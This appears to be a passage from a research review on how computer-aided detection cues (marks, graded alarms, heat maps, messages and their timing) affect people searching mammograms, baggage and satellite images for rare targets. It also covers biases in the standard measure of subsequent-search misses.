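Kunar and colleagues pasted in cancers that were clearly distinguishable once a person looked at them, so a student who missed one had probably stopped searching too early or pressed the wrong key. The experiments are therefore useful for studying the quitting threshold, but less useful for studying how people judge ambiguous objects. Radiologists often face such objects, as do imagery analysts who must tell a partly hidden vehicle from a shed.

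The students also knew exactly what to look for. Kunar and Watson, for example, used the same four cancers and four benign masses in training, practice and the experiment itself. Real cancers vary far more. People who are less sure what a target looks like may rely more on cues, as they seemed to when Kunar and colleagues moved from one cancer to eight masses. Professionals' years of training could make them less dependent on cues, but an experiment with students cannot test this.

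Most of the later experiments on cues also use 10% as their low prevalence, which requires far fewer images. In the 2005 results of Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, misses rose by 23 percentage points, but only 9 of those points came from the drop in prevalence from 50% to 10%. In Kunar's set with 10% prevalence, one in 35 images without a cue contained a cancer, compared with one in 188 in the 2% set. People in the 10% experiments had more reason to search images without a cue, so these experiments may underestimate how much missing cues increase misses in real screening.

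Students also have little at stake. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested whether motivation matters, using mammograms without cues. Each volunteer searched 500 images, 20 of which contained a cancer. Volunteers who were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, twice the usual rate, then missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Their d′ did not change, so they had only loosened their criterion. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters but not cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers, which suggests that low motivation explains part of the students' miss rate. Low motivation is less likely to explain the 30% that radiologists missed in the clinic, where they believed every case was a real patient.

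## Experiments on images with more than one target

Kunar and colleagues' images each held at most one target, so participants could not find a marked cancer and then miss an unmarked one in the same image. The same kind of miss can easily happen in overhead images. Even without software, finding one target lowers the chance of finding the next. Psychologists call the resulting errors subsequent-search misses. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, cites an estimate that these errors make up as much as a third of certain kinds of radiological misreading.

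### From chest radiographs to letters on a screen

Tuddenham suggested in 1962 that radiologists who find one abnormality may feel satisfied that they have understood the image, and stop looking. This idea gave the effect its older name, satisfaction of search, but nobody tested it for about 30 years. In 1990, Berbaum's group introduced the design that most radiology studies have used since. They showed readers two versions of the same chest radiograph, one with a simulated nodule (a small round spot in the lung) added. Because the versions were otherwise identical, any difference in how well readers detected the other abnormalities had to come from the nodule.

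The effect in chest radiographs has changed since then. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 digital radiographs with and without an added nodule. The nodule no longer reduced accuracy. It changed only the radiologists' criterion, making them more reluctant to report other abnormalities. They spent just as long on the images, so the reluctance did not come from a shorter search. The researchers also reanalysed the older film studies and found the same reluctance, along with a loss of accuracy. They could not explain the change, but they suggest that radiologists' training and practice may have played a part.

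Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, ran ten laboratory experiments on untrained people. In the type of display that became standard, people look for Ts among shapes resembling Ls, and an image may contain a dark T, a pale T, both or neither. People missed the pale T more often when they had found a dark one, so the effect does not depend on medical images or medical training.

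### The standard measure and its bias

Fleck and colleagues compared the hit rate for pale Ts that appeared alone with the hit rate for pale Ts in images where people also found the dark one, in either order. From about 2013, Cain, Adamo, Mitroff and others counted only images in which people found the dark T first, since the theories are about what a first find does to the search that follows. If A is the target of interest and B is the other one, the measure is:

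Second-target hit rate = images where the searcher found B and then A / all images where the searcher found B first

Researchers subtract this from the hit rate for A alone, and take the difference as the size of the effect.

Adamo and three other researchers pointed out in 2019 that the restriction to images where B came first introduced a bias. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, calculated how large it can be. Their numbers can be applied to an analyst who searches 1,000 satellite images without software, each containing a missile launcher (B) and a support vehicle (A). The analyst finds 90% of the launchers and 65% of the vehicles, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. The analyst will then find both in 585 images, only the launcher in 315, only the vehicle in 65 and neither in 35. If the launcher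 comes first in 468 of the 585 double finds, the second-target hit rate is 468 / (468 + 315), or about 60%. This is 5 points below the overall hit rate for vehicles, even though finding the launcher had no effect on finding the vehicle.

The gap appears because the calculation leaves out the 117 images in which the analyst found the vehicle first, and the vehicle was usually easy to see in those images. The hit rate for vehicles alone includes both easy and hard vehicles.

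Becker and colleagues therefore calculate what the second-target hit rate would be if the two finds were independent, and compare the observed rate with that. Their formula simplifies to:

Expected second-target hit rate = a × r / (a × r + 1 − a)

Here a is the hit rate for A alone, and r is the share of double finds in which B came first. If a is 65%, the expected rate is 65% when B always comes first, 60% when it does so 80% of the time, and 48% when the two targets are equally likely to come first. The standard measure can therefore show a false effect of 17 points when two targets are equally easy to spot.

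Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own experiments, in which 59 students looked for Ts and Os. The standard measure showed a significant effect in both. After correction the effect disappeared, and the data favoured no effect by a factor of at least 4.5. They then reanalysed an experiment by Adamo's group, which tested 30 people with dark and pale Ts. The table gives the effect size in those data, calculated in five ways. Cohen's d here is the average difference between the two hit rates divided by how much that difference varies from person to person.

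| Calculation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Fleck and colleagues' measure, with the dark T found first or second | 0.93 |
| Standard measure, with the dark T found first | 1.63 |
| Standard measure, compared only with single-target images of the same layout | 1.50 |
| Becker and colleagues' correction, using the observed order of finds | 0.95 |
| Becker and colleagues' correction, estimating the order from search times for single targets | 0.79 |

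The effect in these data is real, but about half as large as the standard measure indicates. Matching layouts, a remedy proposed by Adamo's group, removed little of the bias because an image's layout explains little of how hard a target is to find on a given occasion. Most published papers do not report enough detail to correct their results, so nobody knows how many of the smaller effects would remain after correction.

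Some of the radiology literature has the same problem. Becker and colleagues quote a later paper by Berbaum's group in which the effect was not significant across all cases, and became significant only when the researchers kept just the 85% in which readers had reported the added abnormality. Berbaum's original 1990 analysis, however, showed an effect even though it included every case, whether or not the reader had found the nodule.

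The measure also depends on how well people detect single targets. In *Great expectations* (2021), two groups received slightly different instructions about how many targets to expect. The groups found both targets about equally often (56% and 53% of the time), but the measured effect differed. A change in the effect may therefore have nothing to do with what happens after people find a first target.

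### Three explanations

The evidence is mixed on Tuddenham's explanation that people stop searching too early. Berbaum's group reported in 1991 that radiologists spent as long on radiographs with several abnormalities as on those with one. In 2013, Cain, Adamo and Mitroff recorded the eye movements of people searching for Ts and found that they rarely stopped right after the first find. They never looked at about half of the second targets they missed, and looked at the other half without reporting them. Radiologists look at a much larger share of what they miss, about 90% in a 1995 study of chest radiographs, so searching longer would not alone recover most of those targets.

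*Satisfaction at last* (2018) provides the best support for early quitting. It measured how long people kept searching after finding a first target. Those who gave up sooner missed more second targets, even after the researchers controlled for differences in sustained attention. Stothart and Brockmole found in 2019 that people who expected another target searched longer. Both results are correlations, so they show that people who search briefly miss more, but not that finding a target shortens the search.

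A second explanation is that finding one target biases people towards similar objects. Biggs and colleagues tested this in 2015 with simulated baggage images and nearly 100 kinds of target. People missed fewer second targets when the two items shared a colour or a category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when they were identical. Adamo and colleagues object that some effect remains even for identical targets, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation. But the baggage studies came before the correction, and the bias it removes is already large when either target is equally likely to be found first, as with two identical ones, which weakens the objection. Becker and colleagues' own experiments count against the explanation more directly, because finding a T or an O did not make people miss the other, although the two look quite different.

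The third explanation is that a found target uses up attention or memory. In an experiment by Cain and Mitroff, people missed fewer second targets when the first one vanished as soon as they found it, which the researchers argue is because people no longer had to keep it in mind. This result is fairly safe from the selection bias, since removing a target after it was found cannot change which one people found first. Adamo's group also found that people often miss a second target if their eyes land on it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the first, a lapse also seen in other attention experiments. Clutter around a target made people miss it more often when it was the second target, but not when it was the only one.

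Such a brief lapse can account for only some of the misses, and the theory does not explain why finding a target should take up so much capacity. Adamo and colleagues propose a mechanism that would combine all three explanations, in which the found target becomes the picture people hold in mind while they search. This picture would bias the search towards lookalikes and take up memory until it fades. They describe this combined theory as largely untested.

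### Does a mark act like a first find?

With a correct cue, the searcher finds one target almost at once. The searcher may then stop early or start looking for similar objects. But the cue also saves the effort of finding the first target, which might leave more attention for the second.

A searcher who rejects a miscue has found nothing, so theories about first finds do not explain why that searcher would miss the real target. They also do not explain the result reported by Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, that airport screeners missed more knives when an explosives alarm marked the wrong place. But a searcher who wrongly accepts a miscue believes that they have found a target, and this might affect the rest of the search just as a real find does.

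There is little direct evidence on correct cues. Adamo and colleagues cite two tests, both by Berbaum's group, that used simulated marks on chest images.

In the first experiment, from 2007, 16 readers saw 57 chest radiographs twice. About half of the radiographs showed some abnormality. In one of the two viewings, each radiograph also had an added nodule, which a white dot on a small copy of the image always marked correctly. Readers were told to check the marked spot on the film, accept or reject it, and then describe anything else abnormal.

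The readers reported more nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without marks. But they detected the other abnormalities slightly less well when there was a marked nodule, with accuracy falling from 0.68 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This fall did not differ significantly from the one in earlier experiments without marks. Readers with marks also seemed to need more evidence before reporting the other abnormalities, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers thought this might mean the readers searched less.

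Perfect marks did not prevent subsequent-search misses or clearly increase them. The experiment could easily have failed to detect an increase, because every nodule had a mark and the only unmarked nodules for comparison came from separate, earlier experiments.

The second test gave a more favourable result. Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest*, had 15 trainee radiologists read 51 CT scans, 24 of which contained faint nodules. Without marks, readers were no worse at detecting the nodules when other abnormalities were present. The researchers suggest that readers detected the nodules so poorly in a general search that their accuracy could hardly have dropped further. In a later session with the nodules marked, readers detected them much more accurately. They also found the unmarked abnormalities just as accurately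 as before, and faster. However, they had already seen the scans, and this familiarity could have hidden a harmful effect of the marks.

Older work on contrast dyes gives some indirect reason for concern about detection cues. Radiologists had more subsequent-search misses when reading abdominal images taken with an injected dye than when reading plain ones, and the researchers suspected that the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image. However, a dye changes the whole image and does not indicate that a computer has found something.

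Writers on AI in radiology sometimes treat the risk as established. In an invented example from *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026), a radiologist confirms a lesion that an AI system has flagged in one breast, stops searching and misses suspicious specks in the other. The example is plausible, but neither of the two experiments shows that the AI's mark would make this error more likely than if the radiologist had found the first lesion unaided.

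### A marked launcher beside an unmarked support vehicle

Suppose software now marks the launcher in each of the 1,000 satellite images from the earlier example, and the analyst always finds it first. If the mark has no effect on the search for support vehicles, the analyst still finds 650 of them. But the standard second-target hit rate rises from 60% to 65%, because the calculation no longer excludes any images. A researcher who relied on that measure would wrongly conclude that marking launchers helps people find vehicles.

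It is safer to count every vehicle found, in any order, and to use three versions of each scene, with the vehicle alone, beside an unmarked launcher, and beside a marked one. If the analyst finds 65%, 60% and 52% of the vehicles in these versions, the launcher lowers the detection rate by 5 percentage points and the mark lowers it by another 8. The two chest studies did not make this three-way comparison within a single balanced experiment.

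The three explanations also suggest different remedies. If the analyst quits too early, a required second look at the rest of the scene should help. If the launcher biases the search towards more launchers, telling the analyst to look specifically for support vehicles may help. If the launcher is taking up memory, hiding it once the analyst has confirmed it should help.

Unlike a dark T, a launcher makes a support vehicle more likely to be nearby. Suppose that 2% of all scenes contain a support vehicle, but 60% of scenes with a launcher do. If the software looks only for launchers, the absence of a mark is not evidence about vehicles, and the chance stays at 60%. If it also looks for vehicles, with the hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10% used earlier, a scene with a launcher and no marked vehicle still has a 25% chance of containing one. For an ordinary scene without a marked vehicle,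 the chance is about 0.5%. An analyst who confirms the launcher and moves on therefore leaves part of the scene unsearched, even though it is far more likely than most to contain a support vehicle.

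## Experiments on how the cue looks and what it says

In most of the experiments so far, the cue was a box or a short message that either appeared or did not. Detection software usually calculates a score for each place in the image, and the designer decides how much of that information the searcher sees. An all-or-none mark appears wherever the score exceeds a cut-off. A graded alarm sorts the scores into a few levels, such as "possible" and "likely". Continuous shading, often called a heat map, colours or brightens every part of the image according to its score.

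### What a cut-off throws away

An all-or-none mark hides the difference between a strong detection and a borderline one, and exaggerates the difference between two borderline scores on opposite sides of the cut-off. The software from the earlier examples, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, illustrates both problems. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, its scores average 0 for target-free images, with a standard deviation of 1, and 2.12 for images with a target. Its cut-off is 1.28. The table shows what a searcher could infer about four images if 10% of all images contain a target.

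| Software's score | Chance of a target, given the score | Cue | Chance of a target, given only the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 87% | Mark | 47% |
| 1.38 | 18% | Mark | 47% |
| 1.18 | 13% | None | 2.4% |
| 0.00 | 1.2% | None | 2.4% |

If the two middle images each show a vehicle, the software has nearly the same evidence for both, but a searcher who sees only the marks has good reason to study the first vehicle and little reason to look for the second.

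A graded alarm with cut-offs at 0.6 and 1.8 would put both vehicles on the same level. It would sort 10,000 images as follows.

| Level | Images with a target | Target-free images | Chance of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 627 | 323 | 66% |
| "Possible" | 309 | 2,145 | 13% |
| No alarm | 64 | 6,532 | 1% |

The single cut-off leaves 200 targets unmarked, and the graded alarm leaves 64. But the graded alarm misses fewer because it marks twice as many images (3,404 instead of 1,700), which an all-or-none mark with a cut-off of 0.6 would also do. Grading adds a division of those 3,404 images into a group where most alarms are right and a group where most are wrong. Without it, 27% of the marks would be right and the searcher could not tell which ones to take more seriously. An experiment that compares a graded alarm with a stricter all-or-none mark therefore changes both the number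 of images marked and whether the marks are graded.

The possible benefit of showing the full score is also fairly small. By Meyer and Kuchar's formulae, a searcher with a d′ of 2 could reach about 2.69 with this software's all-or-none marks and about 2.92 with its full scores. The marks alone can therefore provide most of the software's possible benefit, if people use them well.

### Alarms with several levels

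The idea of a graded alarm comes from work on cockpits and control rooms, where people have to watch several things at once. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz gave people a continuous tracking task and a second task in which they judged from a display of four numbers whether a signal was present. An automatic monitor helped them with an alarm that had four levels, from no alarm to urgent. The monitor could improve performance on both tasks, and the graded version could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

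Bartlett and McCarley list several later studies that found graded cues better than all-or-none ones. The closest to imagery analysis is a 2002 experiment by St. John and Manes, in which a visual search aid ranked possible target locations on a five-level scale. Wiczorek and Manzey also found a benefit in 2014. Bartlett and McCarley also list studies that did not reproduce the advantage, including *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), which found no benefit of a three-level alert over a two-level one, and *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), which tested whether the number of levels matters.

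Results may be mixed partly because people simplify the scale. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people given a four-level alarm might treat the two lower levels alike and the two upper levels alike, as if it were an all-or-none alarm with a strict cut-off. They therefore compared graded alarms with both a strict and a lenient all-or-none alarm, which helps to separate the effect of grading from that of the cut-off. Grading can limit the cry-wolf effect to the weaker alarms, but some real targets get only a weak alarm. In the example above, someone who dismissed every "possible" alarm would act on alarms for only 627 of the 1,000 targets, fewer than the 800 that the original mark covered.

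Designers could also keep the all-or-none mark and lower its cut-off. Wickens and Colcombe's findings support this for alerts that accompany another task. An alert that missed too much was harmful, while one that gave four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and performance on the other task. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, had people screen simulated baggage with a 95%-reliable aid that tended towards either misses or false alarms. Contrary to earlier research, the aid's false alarms did not harm performance more than its misses did. Neither result shows where to put the cut-off for rare targets, when false alarms can outnumber misses by hundreds to one.

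### Graded marks on medical images

Mammography software has used graded marks for many years. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* examined a program that marked screening mammograms with larger prompts where it estimated a higher likelihood of cancer. At the chosen settings, the program detected about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications (small calcium deposits that can indicate cancer), and placed about 2.5 false marks on each four-film case. The size of a mark could help a reader decide which marks to take seriously, but it could not help with the about 15% of masses that the program left unmarked.

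The same limit applied to a scheme that Shalom Buchbinder of Staten Island University Hospital presented in 2005. Ridley reports in *Classification offers help for dismissed true-positive CAD marks* that the scheme divided marks into two levels of suspicion so that radiologists would be less likely to dismiss correct ones. The two levels could reduce misses caused by weak compliance, but grading can reduce misses caused by reliance only if the system also marks areas that scored below the old cut-off.

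Deep-learning tools can show much more detail than older programs, but not necessarily for every part of an image. *Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response* describes an older commercial program and a newer one. The older program marks calcifications with a triangle, masses with an asterisk and a combination of the two with a cross. The newer one, Lunit INSIGHT, outlines or colours a suspicious area and gives it a score from 0 to 100%, with higher scores meaning that cancer is more likely. The score lets a reader tell a strong finding from a weak one, but it accompanies an area the program has already marked as suspicious.

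A study of such a display would have to report uncued cancers separately, since overall accuracy could rise just because readers dismiss more of the low-scoring false marks.

### Shading instead of boxes

Continuous shading removes the sharp line between marked and unmarked places. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) compared continuous shading with all-or-none marks, using untrained observers and artificial displays. Each item had a noisy colour signal that observers could see and a second noisy signal that only the simulated software could use. Observers generally performed better overall with cues that varied with the strength of the second signal than with all-or-none cues, whether targets were common or rare.

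In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) test cues intended for satellite and medical imagery. They write that human experts typically reject hard highlighting, which puts boxes around likely targets. Their alternative, soft highlighting, makes each region stand out more or less according to the software's confidence. In experiments with both synthetic and natural images, people performed better with soft than with hard highlighting.

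Both results favour shading, but an overall gain can hide a loss on the targets that the software scores lowest. In the worked example, shading would help with the vehicle that scored 1.18, because its part of the image would look almost as suspicious as a marked one. It would not help with a vehicle that scored 0, which would look like ordinary ground. If the display also dims low-scoring regions, such a vehicle could be harder to see than in the original image. Shading is therefore most promising for targets that the software nearly marked. The searcher still has to check places that seem clear to find targets that scored very low.

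A heat map of the network's scores would have shown the missile site that all of Marcum and colleagues' reviewers missed, but only if it was drawn before the grouping program discarded isolated detections. The stage at which the software produces the display can therefore matter as much as how the display looks.

### Why the format made no difference to the dot task

Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments seem to contradict the studies that favour graded cues. People judged whether blue or orange dots were more common, with help from an aid. Their d′ rose by 0.48 when the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence along with its answer, and by 0.55 when it gave only the answer. In a third experiment, the aid again gave the number and people earned points for correct answers, and the gain was 0.58.

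The numbers may have been hard to interpret. The aid might show "Orange 2.14", for example, and people knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Bartlett and McCarley (2019) therefore tried other formats in three further experiments, reported in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*. In the first two, the aid gave the raw number, a likelihood ratio (how much more likely the evidence was under one answer than the other) or a confidence rating. In the third, it gave its confidence in words, alone or with a visual scale. People performed about equally well with all the formats, and still fell far short of the ideal. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format is unlikely to dramatically improve how people use such aids.

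However, the format could not have improved performance much. In the first 2017 experiment, a person who made ideal use of the numbers would have had a d′ only about 0.31 higher than one who made ideal use of the plain answers. The actual participants fell 0.75 short of the ideal for plain answers, mainly because they gave the aid's answer too little weight, and more detail about the answer does not solve that. The comparison between the first two experiments was also imprecise. Its 95% interval ran from a benefit of 0.27 from the numbers to a harm of 0.41, so the numbers could have provided most of the possible benefit without the experiments detecting it.

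The dot task also leaves out several things that graded cues might be good for:

- A dot image requires no search, so a confidence number cannot direct anyone's eyes. A ranked list of locations or a shaded image can help people look first where a target is most likely.
- People judging dots had nothing else to do. In the alarm experiments, a graded alarm could help them decide when to interrupt another task. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wickens and Colcombe also gave people another task and found no benefit.
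- Half of the dot images counted as targets, so the aid's "yes" was right 93% of the time. At 1% prevalence it would have been right about 12% of the time, and people would have had more use for a number that helped them sort out the false alarms.

All three differences make a graded cue more useful to an analyst searching large areas for rare objects than it was to participants in the dot task. The experiments with search displays are therefore the better guide, although they involved simpler decisions than most imagery analysis does.

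Explaining a cue may also help people more than giving a confidence number. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) varied what people were told about an automated adviser's confidence and how much of its reasoning they could see. When people saw more of the reasoning, they used the advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster. An imagery tool could similarly show which features of an object led to a detection. This would help people judge the marks, but the tool would give no explanation for targets it left unmarked.

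### Warning people that the software can be wrong

Designers can also leave the marks as they are and change what people know about them. Kunar and Watson tested this in three experiments, each with 40 untrained volunteers. In the first, half of the volunteers read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This sentence, in bold red type, had no detectable effect on misses or false alarms.

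In the second experiment, the researchers made both messages stronger. One group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and should be used. The other read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. The table compares the warned and encouraged groups in this experiment and in the third, where cancers were rarer.

| Type of image | Half of the images contained a cancer | 10% of the images contained a cancer |
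|---|---|---|
| Correct cue | No clear difference in misses | No clear difference in misses |
| Miscue | Fewer misses | No clear difference in misses |
| Silence with a cancer present | No clear difference in misses | No clear difference in misses |
| False alarm by the software | Fewer false alarms | Fewer false alarms |
| Correct silence | No clear difference in false alarms | No clear difference in false alarms |

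The warning had no measurable effect on whether volunteers found cancers in images without any box, even when cancers were common. This may be because the volunteers read only that boxes were often wrong, not that an image without a box could contain a cancer. A warning about missing boxes might work better, but these experiments cannot show whether it would.

The evidence that the warned group missed fewer cancers after miscues is also weak. The Bayes factor was only about 2, meaning the data were about twice as likely if the two groups differed as if they did not. The evidence for a higher d′ on miscued images was much stronger, with a Bayes factor of 36, but d′ also depends on false alarms. The warned group therefore clearly became better at judging images with a wrong box, but how much of that improvement was in finding cancers is less certain.

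The warned volunteers answered in 1.60 seconds on average, compared with 1.74 seconds for the encouraged group. They may have spent less time on the boxes and more on the rest of the image, but the average times do not show whether they did.

The experiment also had no group with neutral instructions, so the warning may have helped, the encouragement may have done harm, or both. If an organisation's staff already know that their software makes mistakes, the benefit of an extra warning could be smaller than the difference between the groups. The comparison is more realistic for staff who have heard mainly the manufacturer's claims, and Kunar and Watson expect most marketing to stress the benefits.

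People who followed an instruction to ignore the boxes would lose useful information. When half of the images contained a cancer, 57% of the boxes were correct. At 10% prevalence, only 20% of the boxes were correct, but a cancer was still more likely when a box was present. The volunteers continued to benefit from correct boxes, which shows that they did not fully ignore them. Kunar and Watson think that a bright box captures attention whether or not people want it to, but they also suggest that people may have learned during the experiment that the boxes were useful.

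### A message instead of a mark

If boxes mislead people mainly by capturing attention, a message beside the image should do less harm. *The message matters* tested this in four experiments with 36 to 39 students each. Each student searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a pasted-in cancer. The software gave a positive message for 20 of those 30 and for 90 of the 270 images without a cancer. The chance of cancer was therefore 18% when there was a positive message and 5% when there wasn't. Students knew that the messages could be wrong, but not how often.

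| Experiment | Positive message | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | No message |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Across the four experiments, students missed cancers more often when the software gave no positive message than when it gave one. They also raised more false alarms when the software wrongly gave a positive message. These messages did not cover or point to any part of the image, so bright marks drawing attention cannot explain all of the over-reliance.

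The gap between cancers with and without a positive message was larger when every image had a message, and students missed more cancers overall in those experiments. The results suggest that an explicit "Cancer Absent" makes people less willing to report a target than no message does, even though the two give the same information in a system that always reports suspected cancers. A label such as "clear" on an empty map tile could have the same effect on an imagery analyst.

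The more definite wording, "Cancer Present", produced a larger gap than "Cancer Likely", perhaps because students relied on it more. But the first experiment, which combined "Cancer Present" with no message on the other images, had the fewest misses overall and no more false alarms than the other experiments. *The message matters* therefore recommends testing this version in clinics. Its advantage may depend on how often the software is right, because two-thirds of the cancers in the experiment had a correct message. If software found only half of the targets, relying on it more could cause more misses than it prevented.

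These comparisons are less secure because different students took part in each experiment. An odd result adds to the doubt: in the second experiment, students missed more cancers when the message was "Cancer Likely" than when there was no message. They may have second-guessed the uncertain wording, but the fourth experiment used the same words and did not produce the same result. The paper does not explain this.

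None of the four groups searched without software, so it is unclear how many of the cancers without a positive message the students would have missed anyway. A message about the whole image also doesn't show where the target is, as a box does. That may matter little for a mammogram that people can examine in two seconds, but an analyst told only "target present" about a satellite scene covering many square kilometres would still have almost all of the searching to do.

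## Experiments on when the cue appears

Designers can also choose when in the work a cue appears. There are four common arrangements, and each can repair different misses.

| Use | Order of steps | Misses it can repair | Misses it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-reader | The software filters or sorts the images, and the person searches those it passes on. | Misses due to fatigue, haste or rarity, since the person sees fewer images and more of them contain targets | Targets in discarded images |
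| Concurrent | The person opens an image with the marks already on it and answers once. | Marked targets that the person would have overlooked or dismissed | Unmarked targets, which the person may look for less carefully |
| Second-reader | The person searches the plain image and answers. The marks then appear, and the person keeps or changes the answer. | Marked targets missed at the first look | Unmarked targets missed at the first look, unless the person searches again |
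| On-request | The person searches the plain image and clicks on a doubtful place. The software shows its mark for that place, if it has one. | Marked targets that the person looked at but would have dismissed | Targets that the person never looked at |

In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 100 targets, the software marks 80 targets and raises 990 false alarms. A person working alone might spend 30 seconds on each image and find 70 targets in 83 hours. With second-reader marks, the person would then return to 1,070 images, which would add three hours at 10 seconds each. If the person and the software err independently, the marks cover 24 of the 30 missed targets, so the total could reach 94. The total will be lower if both tend to miss the same targets.

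In first-reader use, the person searches only the 1,070 marked images, which takes about nine hours. But even a perfect searcher could find only 80 targets, because the other 20 are in the discarded images.

### Searching first and seeing the cue afterwards

Kunar compared concurrent and second-reader use with 20 students, who each searched 1,000 mammograms per condition. The mix of correct, wrong and missing cues was the one described earlier. In the second-reader condition, students answered "present" or "absent", then saw the boxes and answered again. The table shows the share of cancers they missed in their final answers.

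| Cancers | Boxes from the start | Boxes after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cue | 6% | 11% |
| Miscue and silence, averaged | about 40% | about 26% |
| Average of the three cue states | 29% | 21% |

Showing the boxes late clearly reduced misses after miscues, but made no clear difference in images where the software marked nothing. False alarms did not differ clearly either, so students did not find more cancers simply by answering "present" more often.

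The middle row is calculated from Kunar's other percentages, assuming that the overall figures weight the three cue states equally, as the statistical test does. On that assumption, because 60% of the cancers had a correct cue, the miss rates across all 100 cancers would be about 20% with early boxes and 17% with late ones, a smaller advantage for late boxes. If the overall figures instead count every cancer equally, students missed about 64% of uncued cancers with early boxes and 36% with late ones.

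Either way, people find more of the uncued cancers but fewer of the cued ones when the boxes appear late, so the better timing depends on the software's hit rate. By the break-even condition, early boxes would lead to fewer misses if the software marked more than about 74% of targets, or about 85% under the second reading. This assumes that people would respond to better software in the same way.

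Students took an average of 1.25 seconds over the first answer and 0.52 seconds over the second, so they hardly searched again. Kunar suggests that a wrong box made them think the software had found something they had missed, so they changed their answer to "present", which would count as a hit even though the box was in the wrong place. But this should also have raised false alarms on boxed images without a cancer, and false alarms on those images were no more common than with early boxes. More likely, students had found many of the miscued cancers before a box could draw their attention elsewhere.

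Boxes shown late may have helped less with correctly cued cancers because people tend to stick to a first answer. Readers also dismissed some correct marks in *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, where six readers rejected 32 of 192 (17%). Most of the nodules they dismissed were hard to see.

In Kunar's other experiment, students could choose after each first answer whether to see the boxes. They did so on 34% of images, and not clearly more often when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when boxes appeared from the start, mainly because they often didn't see a correct box. Their false alarm rate was lower, 17% compared with 30%. This experiment is less reliable because Kunar discarded about 14% of the answers, nearly all of them given in under a fifth of a second.

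### Is a late cue better than none?

Neither of Kunar's experiments had a condition without software, so they cannot show that late boxes are better than no boxes. Experiments at the Visual Attention Lab of a Boston hospital, listed in the trial directories Veeva and Syfrah, give some reason to doubt that they are. People judged which colour was more common among a set of shapes. With a simulated AI as second reader, they did better than alone when half of the sets were "bad", but significantly worse when only 10% were. But the task required almost no search, so it could not show whether late cues help people find targets they have overlooked.

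Radiology studies with more frequent targets usually find that cues help. Paquerault and colleagues had seven readers search two sets of 100 mammograms with simulated masses. For faint masses, the hit rate was 42% without software, 54% with second-reader marks and 59% with concurrent marks. For clearer masses, the rates were 75%, 79% and 80%. The software alone found 71–74% of masses in both sets, so it helped most with the faint masses, which it found much more often than unaided readers did. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of marks.

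In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers looked for polyps in CT scans of the bowel. They identified 57.5% of the patients with polyps before seeing the CAD marks and 64.4% afterward, while their false alarm rate rose from 9% to 11%.

A second person may help more than software, because that person can also find targets the software missed. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* describes a Dutch study of 12 radiologists and 300 chest radiographs. Radiologists working alone found 64% of lung nodules, compared with 67.8% when they used software and 73.1% when the researchers combined two people's readings.

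*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether professionals use late advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI flagged any finding it scored at 60% confidence or higher. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them after giving a provisional answer. Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI.

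Findings just above and just below the 60% cut-off should be similar, so comparing them also helps separate the effect of a flag from the effect of difficulty. The table shows how often radiologists reported the findings in each group.

| AI's confidence | Flags from the start | Flags after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

The gap was 28 points with early flags and 15 with late ones. Because late flags changed so few answers, much of the 15-point gap probably came from the images themselves. Early flags therefore influenced the radiologists, but made little difference to their accuracy because the radiologists followed wrong flags as well as right ones. When the AI missed a finding on which experts usually agree, the radiologists also missed it 27% of the time with early flags and 25% of the time with late ones. That difference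 is too small to mean much in groups of this size.

Late flags did not measurably slow the radiologists down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. People vary greatly in speed, though, so the study could have missed a moderate slowdown. An analyst who must reopen a large satellite scene and find the marked place again might also lose more time than a radiologist looking at a single X-ray.

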